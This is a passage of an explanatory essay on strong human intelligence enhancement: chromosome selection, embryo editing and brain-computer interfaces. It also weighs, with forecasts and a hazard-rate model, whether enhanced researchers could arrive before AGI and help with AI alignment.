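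Chromosome selection is more powerful than embryo selection because it chooses among smaller pieces. Even the best of ten embryos will have many mediocre chromosomes among its 46. Suppose a laboratory could instead take, for each chromosome, the better of each parent's two copies. If all 46 contributed equally to the spread of the score, each would have an SD of 1/√46, or 0.147, of the score's own SD. The better of two copies is on average 0.56 of that amount above the mean. Over 46 chromosomes, this adds up to 3.8 SDs of the score, compared with 1.1 for the best of ten embryos. With an R² of 12 per cent, one couple's child would gain about 20 IQ points (slightly fewer in reality, since chromosomes differ in size). Choosing the best of nine copies each time would raise the total to about 10 SDs, but would require several more genetic parents.

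The arithmetic is simple, but the laboratory work is difficult because researchers would have to identify individual chromosomes without destroying them, move them intact between cells and end up with exactly the right set.

Editing could introduce variants that neither parent carries, but it would need a great many changes. Suppose that 10,000 variants with equal effects explain 35 per cent of the variance in intelligence, and that half of all copies are the version that raises it. Each edit would then add about an eighth of an IQ point, and 30 points would take around 240 edits. Editing the variants with the largest effects first would reduce the number, but probably not to a handful. Denecke and Korpan therefore propose to edit in rounds. A laboratory would edit stem cells, read their DNA, keep a cell with the intended changes and no serious damage, grow more cells from it and edit those.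 It would try to make a child only after the last round.

### Could it add 50 points?

Benson-Tilsen's main estimate covers all these methods at once. It assumes a polygenic score that explains a little over a ninth of the variance in IQ, so its correlation with IQ is at least a third. Raising that score by 10 SDs should then raise IQ by a third as much, which is 3.3 SDs or 50 points. The expected IQ of a child of average parents would be 150.

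He calls the problem of knowing which genome to aim for "already solved well enough". But the accuracy of the public score he relies on was measured across a population, and the difference between siblings matters even more here than in choosing an embryo. If half of the correlation disappears within families, as Lin and colleagues found, the gain from 10 SDs is about 26 points. With the commercial score's corrected figure, it is about 67. Either gain would be worth having, but only the larger is clearly strong enhancement. More sibling data could show fairly inexpensively which estimate is closer.

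More data of the same kind cannot show whether the effects stay linear. In a normal distribution, the highest score among everyone alive would be a little over 6 SDs above average, so a genome at 10 SDs would be unlike any that geneticists have studied. Each variant's estimated effect is its average effect in people who have an ordinary mixture of other variants. Fifty variants that each make some brain process slightly more active might cause harm in combination even if none of them would alone.

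Breeding gives some reason for optimism, because farmers have pushed traits such as the growth of chickens far beyond their original range, and the response did not suddenly stop. It also shows the danger, since fast-growing chickens often have weak legs and hearts. Breeders move gradually and can inspect a living generation after every step, whereas a laboratory could go from ordinary parents to a 10-SD genome without seeing any children in between. A cautious programme would stop at 2 or 3 SDs first and wait to see how those children turned out, but it would lose much of the speed that makes these methods attractive.

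The estimate also depends on knowing which variants cause the effect. An association study often identifies a variant that has no effect itself but sits near one that does. This matters little for selection, because the two are usually inherited together, although repeated rounds of recombination will gradually separate them. It is a serious problem for editing, because changing the non-causal variant would achieve nothing and still carry the risk of an edit. An editor must therefore work from a shorter list of variants that researchers have good reason to think are causal, and can expect a smaller gain from each SD of the score than a breeder would.

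Benson-Tilsen thinks the main bottleneck is the cell's epigenetic state, rather than any of these. This state consists of chemical marks on DNA that help determine which genes are active. Eggs and sperm carry different marks, and an embryo needs one set of each to develop normally. Cells that have spent months in a dish tend to have the wrong marks, so a laboratory could assemble a genome with an excellent score and be unable to grow a healthy child from it. Researchers do not fully know what the correct state is, and cannot yet reliably put a cell into it. One solution would be to take whole chromosomes from natural sperm or newly fertilised eggs, which already have the right marks. This makes chromosome selection more promising than its mechanical difficulties suggest.

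Even complete success would leave a wide spread of outcomes. A score that explains an eighth of the variance leaves the rest to other genes, upbringing and luck, so among children with an expected IQ of 150, most would fall between about 122 and 178. That spread hardly matters to anyone who wants a group of exceptional researchers. Benson-Tilsen has a more demanding goal: he wants many people 7 SDs above average. A gain of 3.3 SDs would achieve that only if the parents were already brilliant or the scores became much better.

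### Editing human embryos

Editing an embryo directly would avoid the months in a dish. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. He had targeted one gene, and the changes he made did not match the natural variant he was trying to imitate.

Later experiments on embryos that nobody intended to implant found worse problems. The usual CRISPR editor contains an enzyme, Cas9, that cuts both strands of the DNA and leaves the cell to repair the break. When Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University used it on a gene involved in blindness, many embryos failed to repair the break, and some of their cells lost part or all of the chromosome. Kathy Niakan's group in London also found large unintended losses of DNA around the cut. Newer editors that change a letter of DNA without cutting both strands should make such losses rarer,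 though they can still alter the wrong site.

Testing the embryo before implantation only partly solves this. An embryo may divide before the editor has finished, leaving its cells with different DNA. The few cells that a clinic removes for testing can look perfect while cells left in the embryo are damaged.

In 2025, two American companies, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced plans to work on editing embryos despite legal bans in many countries. Both said their purpose was to prevent inherited disease, and neither had evidence at the outset that anyone could safely edit a human embryo. Herasight, which would benefit if editing stayed difficult, does not expect much competition soon. Herasight's Anomaly told SynBioBeta, in *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, that making many edits at once "may be quite a few years away".

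Preventing a single-gene disease might take one edit, but a large gain in intelligence could take hundreds. If each edit had a 1 per cent chance of doing serious damage, independently of the others, only about 9 per cent of embryos would come through 240 edits unharmed. At a tenth of that risk, about 79 per cent would, which is still far too few for a medical procedure on healthy children. Editing stem cells instead could avoid this problem, because a laboratory can discard the damaged cells after each round and continue with the rest. But the laboratory would then have to produce an embryo with the right epigenetic marks from a cell that has spent months in a dish, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

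## Brain-computer interfaces as a way to think better

Surgeons could implant a brain-computer interface in an adult already trained for intellectual work. The evolutionary objection to drugs applies only weakly to wires and computers. So far, almost everyone with a long-term interface has been a patient, usually a paralysed person who uses it to type, speak or move a cursor. To improve a healthy person's thinking, an implant would have to do more than replace lost movement or speech.

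### Reading from the brain

When a neuron fires, the voltage around it briefly changes. An electrode close enough can record each firing, but one further away records only the combined activity of many thousands of cells. Designers have to balance detail against safety, because placing electrodes closer to neurons can do more damage to the brain. The Utah array, a small square of stiff needles, and the flexible threads made by Neuralink both enter the brain and record individual neurons. Surface grids rest on the brain and cover more of it in less detail. Synchron's Stentrode sits inside a large vein beside the motor cortex, the area that controls movement. Surgeons can insert it without opening the skull, but its signal is weaker. *From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi et al., 2026) concludes that no design is best in every respect.

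The most detailed record of daily use comes from a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. UC Davis Health (2026) names him as Casey Harrell. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how his implant works. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that controls speech. Neurons there still fire when Harrell tries to speak, although few people can understand the sounds he makes. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network converts their activity into a probability for each phoneme, or basic sound, of English. A language model then finds the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000. To move a cursor, Harrell imagines moving his right hand, and separate decoders turn the resulting neural activity into movements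 and clicks.

The language model makes up for much of the missing information, but it can also hide mistakes, because almost anything it produces sounds like English. For example, Harrell rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" only "mostly correct". Both kinds of decoder interpret commands to muscles, which the brain issues after a person has decided what to say or do, so they don't speed up the decision itself.

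### Why writing is harder

A decoder can work from a few hundred neurons for the same reason that a pollster can predict an election from a small sample, but producing a particular thought requires influencing far more neurons. A pulse of current excites whatever cells and fibres lie near the electrode, in a pattern the brain would not produce itself. Researchers can train a speech decoder by asking someone to attempt a known sentence, but nobody knows which pattern of firing amounts to understanding a theorem, and it probably differs from one person to the next.

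Touch is easier because the brain maps the body, so an electrode's position largely determines where a person feels the touch. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) describes five people who received more than 170 million pulses over periods of two to ten years. On 53 occasions a sensation continued after the pulses stopped, usually for less than ten seconds and never painfully. The current needed to produce a sensation tended to rise each year, but the person with the longest record could still feel touches after ten years.

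In 2018, Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues reported that epilepsy patients remembered about 15 per cent more words from a list if a computer stimulated the temporal lobe when activity there predicted poor learning. This is the nearest thing to an implant that improves thinking. But epilepsy often impairs memory, so the stimulation may have reduced an impairment rather than raised memory above its normal level.

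Writing a skill into a brain would be harder still. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) considers copying a pattern of activity from one pianist's brain to another's. The pattern would work only if it also fitted the second pianist's hands, muscles, senses and habits of correcting errors. Jiang thinks stimulation might still speed up ordinary practice, and leaves open whether purely factual knowledge could be written into a brain.

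### What the trials have restored

Few people have these implants. Xing and colleagues cite a count of 67 people in 28 long-term trials between 1998 and 2023, though a review with broader criteria counted 214. Neuralink has since implanted devices in more than 30 people, according to *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026). The table lists the main trials discussed here.

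| Trial | Participants | Implant |
|---|---|---|
| BrainGate2 | Harrell (known as T15) and T12, both with ALS; two typists, one with ALS and one with a spinal cord injury | Arrays in the motor cortex; 256 electrodes for Harrell |
| BRAVO | A woman who lost her speech after a stroke | Surface grid over the speech areas |
| Neuralink's PRIME and related trials | More than 30 people, including Noland Arbaugh (spinal cord injury) and Bradford Smith (ALS) | 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads |
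| SWITCH | Four people with ALS | Stentrode with 16 electrodes |
| Utrecht | A woman with ALS | Surface electrodes |
| Pittsburgh | Four men with spinal cord injuries (C2, P2, P3 and P4) | Two arrays in the motor cortex and two in the touch area |
| Caltech | Two men with spinal cord injuries (JJ and RD) | Electrodes in the posterior parietal cortex, which helps plan movements |

Harrell used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He produced almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute, and kept a full-time job. He rated 53 per cent of sentences exactly right, corrected another 13 per cent and rated 26 per cent mostly right. Card and colleagues report accuracy of over 99 per cent, but they measured it in tests where he repeated sentences from a screen. In tests comparing two ways of speaking, he reached that accuracy at about 31 words a minute when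 making sounds, and 96.5 per cent at 50 words a minute when only mouthing the words.

Other speeds also depend on the task. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) lists 62 words a minute for T12, but nearly a quarter of her words were wrong when she used a large vocabulary. The woman with the surface grid reached 91 words a minute with only 50 set phrases, and about 48 with a vocabulary of 1,024 words. One of the BrainGate typists, who imagined moving his fingers on a keyboard, reached 22 words a minute with 1.6 per cent of words wrong, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). Neuralink says its participants have typed at up to 40 words a minute, and Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives the company's target as 140, the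 speed of conversation.

Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second. Choosing one square from a grid of 1,024 conveys ten bits, so a person who picks the right square once a second scores about ten. Harrell scored 2.9. Able-bodied people score 8 to 10 with a mouse, and Neuralink says a participant named Nick exceeded 10 in his first week. His score is impressive if it holds up outside the company's own tests, but it only brings a paralysed person level with someone using a mouse.

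Some implants have lasted for years. The Utrecht participant used hers at home for almost seven years, and for more than three of those it was her only way to start a conversation. She stopped after seven and a half years because control had become unreliable, though nobody found a fault in the device. *Using transient, effector-specific neural responses to gate decoding for brain–computer interfaces* draws on recordings from the Pittsburgh participant P2 that were made up to nine years after surgery.

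Neuralink's first implants were less stable. Electrode threads pulled back from Arbaugh's brain, and only 39% of electrodes worked in the next patient, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*. The company then made changes, and Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports its claim that the signal improved in 18 of the following 20 participants.

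The evidence on BrainGate's safety is better. Among 14 people followed between 2004 and 2021, investigators attributed 68 adverse events to the device, six of them serious. About half of the 68 involved skin irritation where the connector passes through the scalp. Someone who cannot speak may well accept such risks, but they are much harder to justify for a healthy person who can already type.

### Ultrasound and genes

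Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, hopes to avoid putting implants into brain tissue. It plans to connect with neurons through molecules and carry signals by ultrasound, but has not announced results in people. The company raised about $250 million in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026).

Ultrasound can already show activity in the human brain by tracking blood flow, which responds a second or more after neurons fire. Bone weakens the sound, so the clearest images come from people with an opening in the skull. In *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) found studies that used ultrasound to map language areas and test its feasibility, but none had established that it could decode what a person was saying.

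Gene-based interfaces would make neurons respond to light or sound, or give off a signal when they fire. The best-known result in people comes from the eye. In 2021, doctors reported that a blind man could locate objects on a table after they gave cells in his retina a gene for a light-sensitive protein. He had to wear goggles that converted the scene into pulses of light. Using the method to enhance thinking would require solving the same delivery problem as editing genes in adult brains.

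### Does bandwidth limit thought?

Neuralink's long-term aim of joining people to AI rests partly on the idea that the brain works quickly but the hands and mouth slow it down. If so, a connection that carries more information per second would let people think and work faster.

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister tested part of this idea in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a survey of how much information people use in different tasks. They found that typing, perception, memory and other tasks all run at about 10 bits a second. A fast typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist conveys about 10 bits a second. By the same method, Harrell's 56 words a minute carry about 5 bits a second, and conversation at 140 words a minute carries about 12. The best speech implants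 would therefore have to more than double their speed to match a healthy person's speech.

The figure counts only choices that change the outcome. Turning one face of a Rubik's cube requires precise control of many muscles, but as Jiang points out, the solver has chosen only which turn to make. An implant can take over the movement without speeding up the next choice.

Nick Bostrom makes a similar argument about input in *Superintelligence*. The eye sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, about a million times the rate Zheng and Meister found in behaviour, and much of the brain is already devoted to interpreting these signals. A healthy person can get more information from a screen than they can absorb, so sending more through an implant would help little unless the brain could process it faster.

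Zheng and Meister measured behaviour, so thought itself may not be limited to 10 bits a second. A person might form plans or ideas much faster than the body can express them. Jiang accepts that this is possible and that nobody has measured it. But the person would still have to decide which ideas to express. An implant that records more of the brain will also pick up words the person considered and rejected, and checking them takes time.

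Difficult intellectual work gives a simpler reason to doubt that bandwidth is the main limit. A mathematician may spend a month on a proof that fills one page. At 10 bits a second, typing the page's 3,000 characters takes about five minutes, so an infinitely fast connection would save only those five minutes. People with ALS can often reason normally after losing nearly all ability to communicate, which also suggests that thought doesn't depend on fast output. Communication still matters to the work, as Engelbart showed by tying a pencil to a brick, which made writing slow and awkward. But removing a severe handicap like that helps far more than slightly improving a tool that already works well.

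Adding electrodes doesn't necessarily raise the rate either. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* reports that Arbaugh reached 9.5 bits a second with only 15 per cent of his electrodes working, because engineers had improved the decoder. More electrodes should still help with tasks more complicated than moving a cursor. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* claims more than 200 bits a second for the company's Connexus implant, but that measures how much data the device can carry, not how fast anyone can think or make decisions.

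### Connecting brains to brains

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen agrees that connecting a brain to a computer is unlikely to improve thinking much, but for a different reason. He argues in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* that nobody knows how to write a program whose output would be useful to neurons in the middle of a thought. Neurons already organise themselves when they connect to other neurons, so he suggests using electrodes and wires to add connections between regions of the same brain. The limit of 10 bits a second would not obviously apply, because the signals would never have to become behaviour.

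About half of the human brain is white matter, the long insulated fibres that connect distant regions, compared with about a tenth of a rodent's. Benson-Tilsen takes this as a sign that long-distance communication is important for intelligence. Wires could carry signals faster than these fibres and take up less space. But a larger brain needs proportionally more wiring just to keep its parts connected, so the comparison with rodents is weaker evidence than it seems and doesn't show that a human brain would benefit from additional wiring.

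He guesses that a major effect on problem-solving would take over a million connections, and says that current implants provide fewer than ten thousand. That is still true. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, and LatestLY's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants* reports that Musk promised a version with three times the capability. Even if that meant 3,000 electrodes, a million would be more than 300 times as many. The gap is wider for connections that can send signals into the brain as well as record from it, since the Pittsburgh participants have at most 128 electrodes in the touch area. For comparison, the bundle that joins the two halves of the brain contains about 200 million fibres.

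Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record. If each killed ten, a million electrodes would kill ten million neurons, less than 0.1% of those in the cortex. That total might be tolerable, but the losses would be concentrated in the regions the electrodes were meant to improve, and each insertion could damage small blood vessels. Electrodes would also not reproduce the signals that neurons often send back across natural connections, which help regulate learning.

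Connecting two people's brains might need only thousands of electrodes in each, which is close to what engineers can make now. The two people could exchange impressions they had not yet put into words, with less delay than in speech. Benson-Tilsen thinks this is worth trying, but doubts that it would greatly improve how well they solve hard problems. People can already combine their knowledge by talking, and it is unclear how much a direct link would add.

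In BrainNet, a 2019 experiment, groups of three healthy volunteers played a game like Tetris without speaking. Two of them could see where the falling block had to go, and sensors on their scalps detected whether they wanted to rotate it. Magnetic stimulation then signalled the answer to the third person, who saw a flash of light for yes and no flash for no. The groups chose correctly about 81 per cent of the time, but each message carried at most one bit, and saying "rotate" would have been quicker and more accurate.

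None of the implant trials was designed to make a healthy person reason better. Neuralink's next trial, LINK, which US regulators allowed in November 2026, will enrol people with ALS and measure safety and independence in daily life, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). Researchers could easily test participants' reasoning with the implant switched on and off, as long as participants used the same method to answer each time. There is little reason to expect current devices to affect reasoning, because they mostly carry commands out of the motor cortex and, in a few people, send sensations of touch back to the brain.

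## Whether enhanced people could arrive before AGI

Of the methods described so far, only changes made before birth could plausibly raise IQ by 30 points or more. Even after a successful experiment, the children would have to grow up before there was a useful result. Benson-Tilsen accepts this drawback, but writes in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* that "we probably have time". Most of the forecasts below suggest that there probably isn't enough time. But he also argues that hurrying would be worthwhile even if AGI will probably come first.

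### Adding up the delay

Benson-Tilsen is one of two founders of the Berkeley Genomics Project, a nonprofit that, according to Undark (2026), aims for safe, accessible and powerful genetic engineering. In Manifund's *accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, an appeal for donations, he says strong germline engineering will probably be feasible "in the next 5-20 years", because the core technologies don't look extremely difficult and there is more than one way to develop it. The optimistic end of that range, five to ten years, assumes plenty of money. He told donors he was living on his savings.

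The table starts from October 2026 and adds nine months of pregnancy and 20 to 25 years of growing up and education.

| Development time | First births | First researchers, at age 20 | First researchers, at age 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2032 | 2052 | 2057 |
| 10 years | 2037 | 2057 | 2062 |
| 20 years | 2047 | 2067 | 2072 |

The figure of 20 to 25 years comes from a critic in the discussion of *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen's post arguing for funding enhancement. Benson-Tilsen prefers 15 to 20, because he thinks the mathematician John von Neumann was doing significant work by about 20. With the lowest figure, 15 years, the first enhanced researchers could start in 2047.

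Safety concerns could easily push the dates back. Gizmodo quotes Bruce Levine, a gene-therapy researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, as saying that scientists lack the tools to make germline editing safe "for at least the next 10 years". His warning is about editing, so it applies less to methods that only select among natural chromosomes. But with any method, each year spent waiting to see how a first, moderately enhanced group turned out would add a year to the timeline. Money can shorten the laboratory work, but there is no known way to make children grow up faster.

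The new researchers would then need time to do their research. Benson-Tilsen's *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022) assumes that they contribute nothing to alignment for the first 20 years after the method exists, and then work through ten successive stages of inquiry averaging two years each. The solution would therefore arrive 40 years after the method, or around 2071 if the method were ready in 2031.

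### What the forecasters expect

Forecasters mean different things by AGI, and some of the distance between their dates comes from that.

| Forecast | What counts as AGI | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system that passes a fairly easy conversation test, does well on school mathematics and a test of common sense, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system that passes a two-hour conversation test with expert judges, scores highly on exams and programming problems, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
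| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if it comes before 2100 |

The Metaculus dates are from July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. Superforecasters are people who predicted unusually well on earlier questions.

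The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which makes them earlier than an unconditional forecast would be. The median panellist gave that assumption an 80 per cent chance of being true, so a median date of 2050 means roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. If that is right, the first enhanced researchers have a slightly better than even chance of starting work in 2052 before AGI exists. If the second Metaculus forecast is right, they will probably start about 20 years after AGI arrives.

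The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, closely follows a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of AI Futures, estimates that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. METR's March 2026 estimate was at least 16 hours. At that rate, seven more doublings would bring it to about 2,000 hours, a working year, in the second half of 2028. This projection does not give a date for AGI, because the tasks are mostly tidy software problems and a system that fails half of them cannot replace the person who does them. METR also regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable.

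Benson-Tilsen's definition is more extreme than any of these. By AGI he means a machine with enough general intelligence to keep improving itself, which would probably take over the world soon after someone built it. A system could meet both Metaculus definitions without meeting his.

### What ten years would be worth

Benson-Tilsen accepts that germline enhancement would be almost useless if AGI arrived within 15 years. But he replies that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and that speeding up a slow solution helps whenever AGI is also slow to arrive.

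Suppose that in any year that begins without AGI, there is a fixed chance *h* that it arrives before the year ends. This is the hazard rate. The chance of getting through one year without AGI is 1 − *h*, and the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. Suppose also that some plan will make AGI safe once it is complete, and that extra effort could complete it in year 40 instead of year 50. The effort makes a difference only if AGI would have arrived between those two dates. The chance of that is:

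(1 − *h*)⁴⁰ − (1 − *h*)⁵⁰

With an annual hazard rate of 5 per cent, the chance of no AGI for 40 years is 12.9 per cent, and for 50 years it is 7.7 per cent. Finishing ten years earlier therefore raises the chance of finishing before AGI by 5.2 percentage points. The table shows results for other rates.

| Yearly chance of AGI | Median arrival | Chance of no AGI by 2052 | Points saved by finishing in year 40, not year 50 |
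|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2061 | 59% | 8.2 |
| 5% | 2040 | 26% | 5.2 |
| 10% | 2033 | 6% | 0.96 |
| 20% | 2029 | 0.3% | 0.01 |

The result for 10 per cent is surprising, because someone who expects AGI by about 2033 should still think that the ten years are worth nearly a percentage point. Benson-Tilsen calls this "quite substantial" when the danger is human extinction. At 20 per cent the benefit almost disappears, falling to about one chance in 8,400.

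On this scale, a median forecast of October 2032 corresponds to a constant hazard of about 11 per cent a year, which gives a saving of about 0.7 points. The expert panel's forecast of 40 per cent by 2050 corresponds to about 2 per cent a year, which is near the rate at which the saving is largest. At a much lower hazard the saving is smaller, because AGI would probably not arrive in the critical decade anyway.

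The 2022 post uses the more detailed version, which includes 20 years of waiting and ten stages of research. With a 5 per cent hazard, having the enhancement method in 5 years rather than 15 saves 4.2 points, and having it in 10 rather than 15 saves 1.8. With a 10 per cent hazard, the first comparison gives about 0.7 points, so the extra detail changes little.

### How much rests on the assumptions

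Few people's beliefs about AGI fit a constant hazard. Someone might think that the present approach to AI will either work soon or meet an obstacle that takes generations to overcome. If they give equal odds to a hazard of 20 per cent and one of 2 per cent, their median for AGI is early, at about 2035. But the saving is the average of 0.01 and 8.2, or about 4 points, which is roughly six times what a constant hazard of 11 per cent would give. Almost all of it comes from the 2 per cent case, in which AI stalls.

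A median forecast date for AGI is not enough to settle whether enhanced people could arrive first. The answer depends on how much probability a person puts on AGI arriving after about 2066, and forecasters rarely have good grounds for a number that far out. Lowering that probability from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent removes a respectable estimated benefit from enhancement, so believers and sceptics can each choose a number that supports their view.

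The formula also assumes that the plan will work. *The benefit of intervening sooner* says its results should be scaled down for the chance that enhanced people never solve alignment and for the chance that AGI would have turned out well without them. Rafe Kennedy, who gave $7,000 to the Berkeley Genomics Project, wrote on Manifund that he expected about a 50 per cent reduction in the risk if the method worked and there was enough time. If we use his figure and give the method an even chance of working, a quarter of each saving remains: 1.3 points at a 5 per cent hazard, 0.24 at 10 per cent and 0.003 at 20 per cent. If there was also an even chance that AGI would have turned out well anyway, each of those figures halves.

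Ten years is also a large acceleration. Biologists are already working on making eggs and sperm from stem cells for other reasons, so a donor can claim credit only for the time the donation saves. If the annual hazard is 5 per cent, finishing in year 48 instead of year 50 raises the chance of finishing ahead of AGI by about 0.8 percentage points, before any of these discounts are applied.

Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ*, written for people who think AGI will come too soon for genetics to help, concludes that enhancement should be a top priority even for those with "confident short timelines". A LessWrong curator, who expects AGI sooner than Benson-Tilsen, endorsed the argument. It holds up reasonably well for someone who puts the chance of AGI at 10 per cent a year, but not for someone who puts it at 20 per cent. The benefit is then 0.003 percentage points, which is too small to compete with anything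 else that might help, whatever plausible value one gives a percentage point.

He also argues to that person that nothing else would help. He thinks that if AGI is five years away and alignment is very hard, the early cases are mostly lost, so people should work on the cases where they can still change the result. He would rather be the third person working on enhancement than the 3,000th working on AI safety.

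Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) partly supports this. The research note compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and argues that strategies that take a long time to work are most valuable in the later worlds. One of its examples is outreach to high-school students, and a 16-year-old can be doing research within a decade. Genetic enhancement is much slower, and the first enhanced researchers in the table above would arrive too late even for the 2045 scenario.

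But Forethought also estimates that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably have the most effect if AGI is 2 to 10 years away, which contradicts the claim that early cases are hopeless. If AGI arrives later, governments and other funders will have had longer to work on the problem, so any one donor can add less. Forethought also puts the value of avoiding a takeover about 55 to 90 per cent higher if AGI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2045, mainly because it expects authoritarian governments to have more influence later. The researchers call these estimates rough, but if they are anywhere near right, the points in Benson-Tilsen's formula, all of which come from after 2066, are worth less than points saved sooner.

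### What a long pause would change

A pause in AI development lowers the hazard rate while it lasts, which can make an earlier solution much more valuable. Suppose the annual hazard is normally 10 per cent, but an effective pause begins now and holds it at zero for 30 years. A solution in year 40 would then face only ten years of ordinary risk, and one in year 50 would face 20. Having the solution in year 40 instead of year 50 would raise the chance that it comes in time by 0.9¹⁰ − 0.9²⁰, or about 23 percentage points, compared with less than one point without the pause. If the pause were imperfect and left a 1 per cent annual hazard, the gain would still be about 17 points.

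Short pauses do very little. Five years at zero hazard would raise the saving from 0.96 to 1.6 points, and the pauses AI companies have made so far lasted weeks. A pause also has to start before AGI arrives, so the large savings from a generation-long pause must be multiplied by the chance that governments agree to one in time and sustain it.

A co-author of *How to Make Superbabies* thinks it more than 90 per cent likely that, on the current path, AGI will come before enhanced children grow up. He thinks gene editing becomes important if an AI disaster changes policy or a war destroys most of the world's chip factories. Gene editing would survive such a war better than AI, because ordinary laboratories all over the world can do the research.

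Enhancement could in turn give people something useful to do during a pause. Benson-Tilsen argues that a pause merely postpones the danger unless a solution is under way. Under the constant-hazard model, if only one solution is in prospect, finishing it a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year. Kennedy gave his money for similar reasons. He thinks the best hope is to stop developing AI for a long time, and that people will then be glad to have started early on whatever comes next.

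Enhancement could have one benefit even before any enhanced children grow up. If it looked likely to succeed, some people might see less need to build AGI to cure diseases or create wealth. Benson-Tilsen presumes this effect is not very large, since many people building AI want money or status and would find another justification.

### Are the short forecasts overconfident?

Benson-Tilsen's remaining objection is to the forecasts. In *New cause area*, he says it doesn't make sense to be more than 80 per cent confident that AGI will arrive within 15 years. That corresponds almost exactly to a constant hazard of 10 per cent a year, whereas 20 per cent a year would imply 96 per cent confidence.

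His first reason is that the rapid improvement of AI systems is weak evidence that researchers have found what makes a mind generally intelligent. He thinks the systems improved mostly by absorbing a vast stock of human writing and learning to reproduce the skills in it. They still need far more examples than people do to learn something new, and are worse at inventing good concepts. His second reason is that he expects AI to speed up the programming in AI research, but doesn't think programming is what holds back the most important discoveries.

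Events in 2026 have weakened the first of these. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules players must work out by experiment. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March, the best AI system scored about 0.5 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the foundation's standard conditions. Copying human text does not easily explain that score, though developers can train systems on similar puzzles, and the foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. It warned that the others could contain errors. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can often check the result, but new proofs are hard to describe as reproductions of old ones.

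The evidence on AI research is more mixed. Anthropic said in September that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company used its own models to make those estimates. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers as an outside check. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. That is close to what Benson-Tilsen would predict, although two papers are a small sample and the main agents used a model that others have since surpassed.

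The forecasters' record also counts against him. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose panel gives the latest dates in the table, says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If cautious forecasters have made the larger errors, a hazard of 10 per cent is easier to defend than it was a few years ago. This would not be enough to justify a constant 20 per cent for decades, which requires near certainty that no serious obstacle remains.

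A commenter on the *FAQ* describes a possibility between the two sides. He expects the language models of 2031 to be able to start building their own successors without human help, by writing new training tasks wherever they find a gap in their skills, and he would call that AGI. But each new skill would require training a new model, so the process might be slower than human research for many years, and people might still be first to discover how to make it fast. Benson-Tilsen found parts of this plausible but thought such a system would only half count as AGI. The event in his 2022 model is the ruin that AGI causes, not its arrival, so if many years separate the two, AGI could appear on Metaculus's date and still leave enhanced people some time to work on the danger.

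## What smarter people would do to AI development

Enhanced researchers who arrived before AGI would reduce the danger only if they did more to make AGI safe than to bring it closer. Many would be good at computing and might be drawn to AI companies, which pay very well. Benson-Tilsen's essay *HIA and X-risk part 1* gives the case for enhancement, and *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists every reason he could think of that it might make things worse. (HIA is human intelligence amplification, and X-risk is existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent.)

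### Why cleverer people might make AI safer

One reason to want smarter people is that today's researchers may be unable to solve the alignment problem. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, says the problem is probably solvable in principle but far beyond present researchers "on the first critical try". It suggests that people slightly smarter than Einstein might notice their own blind spots and develop a theory of intelligence that worked the first time, though it does not claim this would be easy or certain. As Benson-Tilsen understands Yudkowsky's plan, it also depends on governments delaying AGI first, because otherwise there would be no time to use the extra ability.

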